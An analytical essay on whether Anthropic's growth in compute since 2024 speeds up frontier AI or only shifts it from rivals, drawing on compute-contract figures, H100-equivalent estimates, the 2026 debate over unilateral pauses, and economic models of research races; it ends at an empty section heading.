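# Does Anthropic's Growth Speed Up Frontier AI or Only Redistribute It?

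## The question and the scale of Anthropic's growth

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has grown since 2024 into one of the largest users of AI computing power, and people who follow the industry disagree about whether that growth has sped up AI progress. Some think it makes powerful systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Others think Anthropic has only taken a share of the chips, money, staff and customers that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, Google and others, which would have reached the same point at about the same time.

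The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Its pace is how soon any developer first reaches a given capability. Anthropic's position is awkward because people who left OpenAI founded it in 2021 out of concern about AI's risks, yet it builds frontier models itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends this as a middle way in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that refusing to build would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while a careful company that succeeds commercially can push others to compete on safety. He also argues that AI companies must now improve their models more slowly.

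### Three counterfactuals

Anyone who says Anthropic sped up frontier AI is comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people in the debate confuse at least three versions of that alternative.

- **Anthropic was never founded.** The founders might have stayed at OpenAI or scattered. This comparison takes in everything the company has ever done, including its published research and the competition it gave OpenAI from the start.
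- **Anthropic stayed small after 2024.** The company keeps the staff and ideas it had then, and goes on doing research, but never signs the contracts that give it computing power on today's scale.
- **Anthropic stops now.** Rivals have already studied its models and responded to them, and its staff, customers and rented chips come free all at once.

The dispute about growth is mainly about what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed small. Evidence about what would happen if it had never been founded, or if it stopped now, need not apply to that case. Where the founders would have worked in 2021 is little evidence of who would have rented a data centre in 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the rocket and AI company SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice.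 If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, another developer could take over those machines fairly quickly, but suppliers might not have built as many machines had Anthropic never grown. Amodei's two arguments are limited in the same way. His defence of building AI at all addresses the case where Anthropic was never founded, and his call to slow down concerns what companies do from now on.

Spending figures can also put a number on "small." According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If its budget had stayed anywhere near the 2023 level, Anthropic would lack almost all the computing power it uses today.

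### When a capability exists and when customers can buy it

A capability exists once a model inside a laboratory has it, but the public gets access only when the model is released, or later if the developer rations access. Growth can change one of these dates without changing the other. Anthropic announced its first agreement with SpaceX in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It said the new capacity would directly help paying subscribers, and on the same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paid plans. Using chips this way lets more people work with an existing model without making a better one exist sooner, at least not directly.

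Release dates still matter to the frontier because rivals react mostly to models they can see and can learn most from models they can use. Public records tend to list release dates, so the earlier date, which defines the pace of the frontier, is much harder to establish.

### The sum

For any single capability, the effect of Anthropic's growth is a number of months:

**Effect on the frontier = Anthropic's lead + induced response + spillover − displacement**

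The lead is how much sooner Anthropic reaches the capability than the next-best developer, and it is zero if another developer gets there first. Induced response is extra or earlier work that rivals do because of something Anthropic did, such as hurrying a training run after a Claude launch. Spillover is progress that rivals make by learning from Anthropic's work, copying it or training on it. Displacement is the delay rivals suffer because Anthropic has chips, money, staff or customers that they would otherwise have had.

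The formula follows from comparing three dates. Anthropic reaches the capability at date A, the best rival reaches it at date R, and the best rival would have reached it at date R₀ had Anthropic stayed small. If Anthropic is first, and a smaller Anthropic would not have been, the capability arrives R₀ − A months early. That difference is the sum of R − A, which is Anthropic's lead, and R₀ − R, which is the effect of Anthropic's growth on the rival's date. Response and spillover make that date earlier, and displacement makes it later.

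Suppose that Anthropic reaches a capability in March and its best rival reaches it in July, a lead of four months. Suppose also that reacting to Claude saved the rival one month, learning from Claude saved it another, and losing chips to Anthropic delayed it by three. Without Anthropic's growth, the rival would have arrived in June, so the growth brought the capability forward by three months (4 + 1 + 1 − 3). If the arrival dates were the same but the lost chips had delayed the rival by seven months, it would have arrived in February without Anthropic's growth. The growth would then have delayed the frontier by a month, even though Anthropic arrived four months before the rival.

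So neither a long lead nor the absence of one settles whether there was acceleration. The lead is also the only term that public data comes close to showing. A common way to estimate it is a leave-one-out frontier, the record of best results recalculated without one developer's models, but this method keeps rivals' actual dates and does not estimate R₀. Displacement counts only if whoever lost the resources was near the frontier. If a chip would otherwise have run a bank's software, the bank loses it, but frontier AI does not slow down.

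### Measuring computing power

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. Data-centre companies usually measure it by the electricity a facility can draw, in gigawatts. A one-gigawatt site needs as much power as nearly a million homes (Fortune, 2025). Announcements do not always make clear whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers. A newsletter article by Parekh (2026) on Anthropic's data centres describes a campus in Louisiana that draws 330 megawatts (0.33 gigawatts) to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute. Parekh's rule of thumb is that each gigawatt costs $50 billion or more.

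Electricity is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts therefore also use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would match the computing power of a mixed collection of chips. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity roughly triples each year in gigawatts and quadruples in H100-equivalents. According to the same source, a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 was 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

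That range is wide partly because converting power into chips takes guesswork. For OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* matches the power added each year to the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so no single company's sales can be used to estimate its mix of chips.

How Anthropic divides its compute between research and inference also matters. Research compute goes into experiments and training, and inference compute runs finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, though it called the estimate somewhat speculative. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned IPO shows $8.9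 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Most of that still went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Research compute most directly affects when a capability first exists, while inference compute affects how many people can use it and earns revenue that helps pay for the research.

### The compute agreements

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. It has worked closely with Amazon since 2023, and said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It made most of its largest agreements within about seven months. The sizes below are as announced, mainly by Anthropic. The date of the Microsoft and Nvidia agreement comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the date of the Fluidstack plan comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

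| Date | Partner | Announced size and timing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fluidstack, a data-centre operator | $50 billion of investment in US infrastructure |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and the chip company Broadcom | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, for more than $100 billion over ten years; nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
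| May 2026 | SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts within the month |

Anthropic presented the April agreements as a response to demand. In its post about the Google and Broadcom deal, Anthropic (2026) said its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its finance chief called the deal the company's most significant compute commitment to date.

The SpaceX capacity arrived fastest because it already existed. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had already moved its own AI training to a newer site, Colossus 2. The arrangement soon grew to include capacity at both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison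 (2026). By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

### Contracted capacity and running capacity

Most of the capacity in these announcements is not yet running. *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's electricity use, reports that the company had contracted about 15 gigawatts by October 2026, but that only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that belonged to specific sites.

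It is harder to say how much of the contracted capacity is running. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of power, so figures for Anthropic come from outsiders. One of the most quoted comes from OpenAI, which told investors in April 2026 that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have seven or eight before the end of 2027, as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI was making the case that it was ahead, so it had a reason to underestimate Anthropic's future capacity. Measured AI, a construction newsletter whose projections Parekh reproduces, also gives 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 but has higher projections, with 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. If that is right, about a third of the contracted capacity will be running at the end of 2026.

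The Fluidstack plan shows how long it can take to get from announcement to operation. By August 2026, nine months after the announcement, investors had committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and project companies had borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres at five sites. Epoch AI found that the first racks of chips had begun to arrive and that the rest of the money was due in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

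The prospectus shows the same gap in dollars. According to Forlini, it puts Anthropic's commitments to future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares that figure with the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year. An amended version of the filing lists $213.8 billion of arrangements that either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals or carry termination rights. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate that only $4.3 billion of this falls before October 2027. These totals measure different things and may overlap, so they should not be added together.

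Anthropic's lead to date rests on the smaller, running part of its capacity, because chips that are not running cannot have trained anything. But a contract can affect the pace of the frontier as soon as it is signed, through displacement if a rival loses its place in the queue for 2027, or through induced response if the rival orders more chips for fear of losing it.

### The quickening of releases

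Claude models have come out at shorter intervals over the same period. In 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family in March, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an upgraded version in October. In 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude 4 in May, then four more models between August and November. The last of these was Claude Opus 4.5, which Epoch AI says arrived around the time AI coding agents reached a critical threshold of usefulness.

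The version numbers rose faster in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 was available by early June, when PitchBook (2026) compared its coding scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were out by 8 September, the date of a speed test that Epoch AI lists, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November.

More frequent releases are weak evidence of a faster frontier, because a developer can divide the same progress among more releases. The improvement from version 4.5 to 4.8 may not be the same size as the improvement from 3 to 3.5. Release dates also depend on more than computing power. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model.

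## Arguments and theory about whether others would do it anyway

### The replaceability argument

The view that Anthropic's growth has only redistributed AI progress depends on replaceability, the degree to which other developers would have done the same work at about the same time. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. At least one rival is level with Anthropic or close behind it.
2. That rival would have worked about as fast without Claude to react to or learn from.
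3. So if Anthropic had stayed small, the same capabilities would have arrived at about the same time, or sooner.

Without Anthropic, a rival's models might have arrived sooner because the rival could have had some of Anthropic's chips, money, staff and customers. The argument needs this transfer of resources only when Anthropic's lead is long, although people often treat it as central. For example, a rival six months behind could have matched Anthropic's release dates only if the extra resources would have saved it six months.

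Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make a related argument about pauses in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report mostly about how Claude speeds up the company's own research. They write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. In their view, a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country, each able to check that the others have stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly kept going could take the lead. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if such checks existed and the other developers at or near the frontier did the same.

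They do not claim that a lone pause would leave the pace unchanged, and their statement, taken literally, implies a delay. If the leading laboratory stops, the frontier does not advance until another laboratory passes the point where the first one stopped, so the delay is as long as the lead was. Their statement also concerns what would happen if Anthropic stopped now, so it is weaker evidence about a world in which the company never grew.

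Favaro and Clark's report gives a reason to think that laboratories are interchangeable. They argue that big new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind all current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and their speed depends mainly on tools and resources. If so, a rival with the same chips and equally good tools would have made most of the same progress.

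But developers' AI tools may not be equally good. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as with no AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. A developer whose newest model speeds up its own research before anyone else can use it could get ahead of rivals with just as many chips. Replaceability therefore also requires that rivals' models help them about as much as Claude helps Anthropic.

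### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, writers who worry about AI's risks began to argue publicly about whether a careful company should stop on its own. They mainly argued about what is right or safe, but each position also assumes something about the pace of AI progress.

The dispute began on 31 October with Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The essay divides plans for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, into two broad kinds. Plan A is a global pause, ideally for decades. Plan C is a fallback if the world fails to agree on a pause. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment (the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend) seriously get as far ahead as they can and stop together just short of superintelligence. They then "burn the lead", using the time before less careful companies catch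 up to do alignment research with the most advanced AI available. At the last possible moment, they release a superintelligence that they hope is safe.

Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters want careful companies to stop immediately, whether or not their rivals do.

Suppose a careful company following Plan C reaches the brink of superintelligence in January, and a reckless rival will reach it in July. The careful company spends the six months on alignment research and releases its system just before the rival would have released its own. The world gets superintelligence about when it would have anyway, but a system just short of superintelligence exists inside the careful company six months early, from January.

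This works only if the rival's July date is fixed. If the rival would have arrived in September without the careful company's products to copy and compete with, the plan gains six months of research with very advanced AI but gives the world two months less time. Alexander would then have to concede that the careful company had sped up the rival, but he could still favour Plan C, since two months of ordinary research may be worth much less than six months with a near-superintelligent assistant.

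Two days later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, picked out this assumption in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He reads Alexander as saying that SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of beliefs, one of which is that racing uses up valuable time. Mowshowitz headed part of his reply "Advancing Capabilities Burns Timeline". That is plainly true of the industry as a whole, but it is true of a single company only if its work moves the frontier, which the replaceability argument denies.

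Mowshowitz agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone carried it out in full, but writes that "on the margin, the sign of impact is not obvious." The same distinction between everyone acting and one company acting applies to pace. If every careful company stopped, the frontier would not advance until the best of the other companies caught up, so the delay would be as long as the careful companies' joint lead. If only one stopped while another careful company was level with it, there might be hardly any delay. One can therefore consistently believe that Anthropic alone is replaceable and that the careful companies as a group are not.

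In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company announces that it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps small-scale capability research. It moves the staff involved to alignment and product work. The company resumes training if others don't pause in response.

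That condition limits the company's possible losses and changes the calculation about pace. Suppose Anthropic has a one-month lead and pauses for three months. If nobody follows, the frontier is delayed by about a month, because a rival then takes the lead. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the other developers join in for a year, the expected delay is 2.1 months (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12), and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. The replaceability argument covers only the likely case, in which nobody follows. Someone who fully accepts it can still expect a lone pause to slow the frontier if they think there is a non-negligible chance that others will follow.

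The transfer of staff also matters. A company that pauses in Irving's way keeps its customers and most of its chips, so its rivals gain much less than they would if it shut down. In practice, it is hard to know when to resume. Irving points out that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals have responded, which companies tend not to do. Managers may wait too long for a response and prolong the pause beyond what they planned, or lose patience and resume before rivals have had time to respond.

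Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, applied similar reasoning to competition between countries. Lifland was writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the effort is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. A pause by one American company holds back the frontier only until the next developer catches up, which may well be another American company, while a pause by all of them holds it back until China does. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he considers necessary, but it can still be much longer than the gap between one American company and the next.

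On 28 November, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounts in practice to the cruder case for winning the AI race, in which the good side must build powerful AI before the bad side does. That is a fair description of Plan C at least until careful companies reach the brink, since they are supposed to widen their lead as much as possible before then.

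A company can widen its lead by taking chips and staff that its rivals needed, so a wider lead doesn't necessarily mean that the frontier is moving faster.

Buterin's objection is a problem for anyone who believes in both Plan C and replaceability, because Plan C is worth little without a substantial lead, and replaceability is most plausible when the lead is short. Defending both requires arguing that the careful company gets its lead mainly by holding its rivals back, which Alexander's outline of Plan C does not specify.

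A day after Buterin, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor CA23 applied the argument to Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026). CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing as fast as possible to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it then plans to pause and use up its lead. CA23 thinks that lead will probably be less than a month.

If that is right, Anthropic cannot have sped up the frontier much just by being ahead. Any large acceleration must have come through rivals who reacted to Claude or learned from it.

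The estimate also depends on CA23's claim that Anthropic is going as fast as it can. Amodei says the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed. If it has held work back, its visible lead is smaller than the lead it could have had.

Alexander answered Buterin with analogies, and Ben Pace (2026) quoted them on 3 December in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* before trying to improve on them. Alexander compares SURA to demanding that Ukraine surrender, or that Democratic candidates drop out mid-race and hand Republicans the win. The election analogy assumes that dropping out cannot affect the pace, because an election takes place on the same day however many candidates withdraw, and only the winner can change.

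Pace's cases assume the opposite. In one of them, a country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and a second country learns of this and starts building its own so that it can make the threat first. The second country's weapons add to the world's stock without replacing anyone else's. Pace also casts the reader as a government that can disrupt both plans, so stopping one country doesn't have to leave the other free to continue. These cases fit AI if Anthropic's models add to what others would have built and someone has the power to restrain every developer. Alexander's fit if the contest will go ahead on much the same timetable whoever takes part. The analogies make these assumptions easy to see but can't establish which is true.

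### Influence on safety and influence on pace

People who defend Anthropic's place at the frontier often believe both that little would change if it stopped, because others would carry on, and that its presence changes a great deal. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because if rivals would behave the same with or without Anthropic, it can't be improving their behaviour. Amodei's defence of building AI relies on the first belief when he warns about authoritarian powers and on the second when he hopes for a "race to the top" on safety.

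The two beliefs are compatible if they concern different kinds of behaviour. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, from the abilities to develop new capabilities safely and to assess their risks. Anthropic could give its rivals better safety methods and better tests for danger without influencing how fast they build. CA23, although critical of the company, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, which is consistent with a lead of less than a month.

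Still, anyone who holds both beliefs has to explain why rivals would follow Anthropic on safety but not on speed. Amodei's race to the top depends on commercial competition. A company that loses customers to a safer product has a reason to make its own product safer, and a company that loses customers to a better coding assistant has the same kind of reason to improve its own assistant quickly.

Anyone who credits Anthropic with changing how rivals handle safety should expect it to have changed their pace as well, unless something explains why it would affect one and not the other. One possible explanation is that rivals are already working as fast as their chips allow, so Claude's success can't make them any faster, while their safety practices still have room to improve. This explanation fails if rivals can respond to competition by raising money and ordering more chips. Another possible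 explanation is that Anthropic influences safety mainly through politics. CA23 lists, among the arguments for Anthropic's strategy, that commercial success helps it influence policy, and a law that makes every developer publish its safety plans could change practice across the industry while barely affecting anyone's speed.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), presents a well-known formal model of an AI race that covers safety but not pace. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses how much effort to put into precautions. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster.

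In this model, adding teams gives each one a stronger reason to skimp on safety in order to win, which can make disaster more likely. Removing a competitor therefore tends to make the remaining teams more careful. Hostility between teams can also raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so can knowing more about one another's abilities. The model doesn't include time, so it can't predict when any team finishes, although more careful teams would presumably finish later if precautions take time. It also gives every team the same motives, so it can't represent the case Anthropic's defenders have in mind, in which the team that leaves is more careful than those that stay.

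### Four laboratories in a race

Economists have modelled the timing of discoveries since the 1970s, usually by treating research as a race whose exact finishing time depends on luck. A simple version of these models shows what the replaceability argument depends on.

If four laboratories are trying to reach the same capability, and each would take a year on average working alone, the expected wait for the first success is three months. This assumes that each laboratory has the same small chance of success in any week, however long it has been trying. The expected wait is then one divided by the sum of the laboratories' success rates. Each laboratory's rate is one success per year, so the combined rate is four per year and the expected wait is a quarter of a year.

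Suppose also that each laboratory starts with one unit of resources and that its success rate equals the square root of its resources. Returns then diminish, so a laboratory needs four times the resources to double its success rate.

If one laboratory disappears along with its resources, the combined rate falls from four to three and the expected wait rises from three months to four, an increase of 33 percent. If the other three instead absorb its resources equally, each has 4/3 units and a rate of about 1.15. Their combined rate is then about 3.46, and the wait is roughly three and a half months, 15 percent longer than before. All the resources are still in use, but they add less to the combined rate when spread across the other three laboratories than they did in the fourth.

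If the others absorb all the freed resources and returns are constant, meaning the success rate is proportional to resources, the combined rate stays at four a year and the wait stays at three months. The replaceability argument is then exactly right in this model. More generally, if the success rate is resources raised to the power *a*, full absorption multiplies the wait by (4/3)^(1−*a*), which is exactly 1 when *a* is one and about 1.15 when *a* is one half.

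A laboratory with no lasting lead can still bring the frontier forward, because it adds another chance of an early success. Suppose there are four equal laboratories. Each comes first a quarter of the time, and when it does, the other three would have needed another four months on average. If one laboratory disappeared and its resources vanished with it, the advance would therefore come a month later on average, which is a quarter of four months.

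In the main version of the question, Anthropic stays small rather than disappearing. The Epoch AI figures given earlier put its 2023 compute spending at about 1 percent of its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory with 1 percent of its former resources keeps 10 percent of its success rate. If one of the four laboratories shrinks this much, the expected wait grows by 29 percent when the lost resources vanish and by 12 percent when the others absorb them. Because of diminishing returns, a small laboratory is more productive relative to its resources, which slightly reduces the effect of growth.

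These percentages come from a toy model and are not estimates for Anthropic. Real laboratories build on their earlier work, so their chance of success rises over time. They also tend to try similar things. If all four follow the same plan, they will succeed at about the same time, and losing one will make little difference.

### How rivals adjust when a competitor leaves

The example fixes how much the other laboratories absorb. In economic models of research races, competitors instead choose their own spending, and the result depends heavily on how they pay for research.

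Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumes that identical firms compete for a prize of fixed value that goes entirely to the first to succeed. Each firm pays for its whole research project at the start, and a larger project gives it a higher success rate. When one firm leaves, each of the others has a better chance of winning and invests more, but not enough to replace the missing firm, so the discovery comes later on average. If four firms follow the square-root rule and don't discount the future, one firm's exit leads the other three to increase their spending by about 19 percent each. The expected wait grows by 22 percent, which is between the results for full absorption and no absorption.

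*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, 1980) changed the model so that firms spend money continuously until one of them wins. More competitors shorten the race, and because each firm then spends for less time, it is worth spending at a higher rate. When a competitor leaves, the discovery is delayed both because there is one fewer firm and because the remaining firms spend at a lower rate. With the square-root rule and no discounting, the wait grows by about 43 percent when one of four firms leaves, whatever the prize is worth.

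AI developers have both upfront and running costs. Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Amazon resembles the upfront investment in Loury's model, while its cancellable contract with SpaceX is closer to the running costs in Lee and Wilde's. In both models, the frontier would slow down without one of its competitors, which counts against strict replaceability. But both assume a single winner and no copying, whereas several AI companies can sell similar AI models at the same time, and those behind can learn from those ahead. A company that expects to do well in second place has less reason to speed up when a competitor gets ahead or to slow down when one leaves.

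Loury, Lee and Wilde also start every firm from the same position. *Competition and Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues (2005), models how the effect of competition changes when one firm is ahead. Each industry has two main firms, which are either level or one step apart. When they are level, tougher competition makes both innovate more, because getting ahead lets a firm escape it. When one has fallen behind, tougher competition may make it innovate less, because catching up would leave little profit for either firm. Together, these effects produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of British companies, and it was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close.

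If CA23 is right that Anthropic leads by less than a month at most, the leading developers are nearly level, and the model suggests that pressure from Anthropic makes the others work harder. Removing Anthropic would ease that pressure, but it is unclear by how much, because the model varies how fiercely two firms compete for customers, but not the number of firms. OpenAI and Google would still be competing closely if Anthropic were small, and a third strong competitor in an industry may matter far less than the second.

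### The case for concentration

Research may also go faster when fewer firms do it. Joseph Schumpeter (1942) argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that large firms with some protection from competition are a powerful source of technical progress, because they can afford big projects and expect to keep the rewards. On this view, Anthropic's growth could have slowed progress at the frontier by splitting resources that would have achieved more together.

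Two features of AI research make this plausible. First, competing developers keep much of their work secret, so they run many of the same experiments and repeat one another's mistakes. Second, the size of the largest training run depends on how many chips one developer can bring together, which may be far fewer than the industry owns. If a capability needs a training run that requires a very large cluster, four developers with medium-sized clusters may not reach it for some time.

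In the four-laboratory example, this corresponds to increasing returns. If each laboratory's success rate equals the square of its resources, and the other three absorb everything the fourth had, the expected wait falls from three months to two and a quarter, so removing a competitor speeds up the frontier. But the formula omits the risk that the remaining developers all back the wrong approach, leaving nobody working on another.

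Anthropic's reports about its own work give some support to each side. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck, which suggests that extra resources in a single organisation bring diminishing returns. But staff also now come up with many more ideas than they can pursue, so the company has plenty of useful work to spend additional resources on.

The balance may change as AI takes over more of the research. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI systems could design their own successors, the pace would depend entirely on how much compute was available or on finding more efficient ways to use it. Staff and customers would matter mainly because they helped a company obtain chips. Anthropic's growth would then advance the frontier faster only if it led suppliers to build more computing power, or if Anthropic got more out of that power than its rivals would have.

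## How much frontier compute Anthropic uses

At the end of 2025, Anthropic used roughly a fifth of the compute available to the five largest American AI developers and between 5 and 14 percent of the world's working AI compute. Both shares are based on Epoch AI's estimates, which the table gives in H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are Google's and Meta's AI labs, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to SpaceX.

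| Developer | End of 2024, median | End of 2025, median | End of 2025, 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

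The 2025 medians add up to about 6.1 million, and Anthropic's 1.19 million is 19 percent of that. Its share would be 11 percent if Anthropic were at the bottom of its range and the other four at the top of theirs, and 33 percent in the opposite case. Both cases are unlikely because they require the Anthropic estimate to be wrong in one direction and all four others to be wrong in the other. If the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for Anthropic's share is about 14 to 26 percent.

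The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives 14 percent, with a range of about 9 to 20. Anthropic's share probably rose during 2025, but the ranges overlap, and Epoch AI used different kinds of evidence for Anthropic in the two years.

These five companies aren't the whole frontier. Epoch AI (2026) started with American developers because it knows them best, and it notes that the leading Chinese laboratories are competitive with fewer resources. Including the Chinese laboratories would lower Anthropic's share somewhat.

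### From power, money and chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares chips by dividing the peak number of 8-bit calculations each can do per second by the H100's figure. Amazon's Trainium2 can do about 1,300 trillion and the H100 about 1,980 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. These figures are from specifications, and chips don't reach them in real use.

The harder problem is finding out how many chips a developer has. For Anthropic, Epoch AI works from electricity:

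1. It starts with OpenAI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for the end of 2025 and, because that figure comes from a rival, allows for anything from about 1.0 to 1.9.
2. It assumes that Trainium2 chips drew about 52 percent of this power. That figure comes mainly from the size of Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic.
3. It converts each megawatt of Trainium2 into about 754 H100-equivalents and each megawatt of Nvidia or Google chips into about 977. The average for Anthropic's mix is 865.
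4. It multiplies 1,377 megawatts, its median for the power, by 865 to get 1.19 million.

The estimate depends much more on Anthropic's total power than on how much of it goes to Trainium2. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20 to 80 percent only lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. If Anthropic had 1.0 gigawatts instead of 1.4, the estimate would fall to about 860,000.

The power estimate could be too high, judging by reported spending. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but its power capacity was estimated at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. If Anthropic got as much compute per dollar as OpenAI, it had only about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of the five developers' total. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late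 in the year, that it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, and that its chips did less work per watt.

Chip counts favour the higher estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, which probably also serves Anthropic, could bring the total to as much as 700,000 H100-equivalents. These two sites could then account for the entire spending-based estimate, which should also cover the many Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents elsewhere, so that estimate is probably too low.

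For 2024, however, Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic, so it estimated compute from spending. Part of the apparent rise in Anthropic's share may come from this change of method. Based on spending, OpenAI had 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000, or 41 percent as much compute. Based on power, Anthropic had 68 percent as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Anthropic's annual cloud bill rose only from 37 percent of OpenAI's in 2024 to 42 percent in 2025.

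The evidence is better for OpenAI and SpaceXAI. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which implies 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Its cloud spending implies 1.64 million. Epoch AI could mostly count SpaceXAI's chips, because the company has described what is in its Colossus data centres. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000 instead of the 615,000 in the table, because it allows for the chance that some newly installed chips were already running. The difference hardly affects Anthropic's share.

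### Why the Google and Meta ranges are so wide

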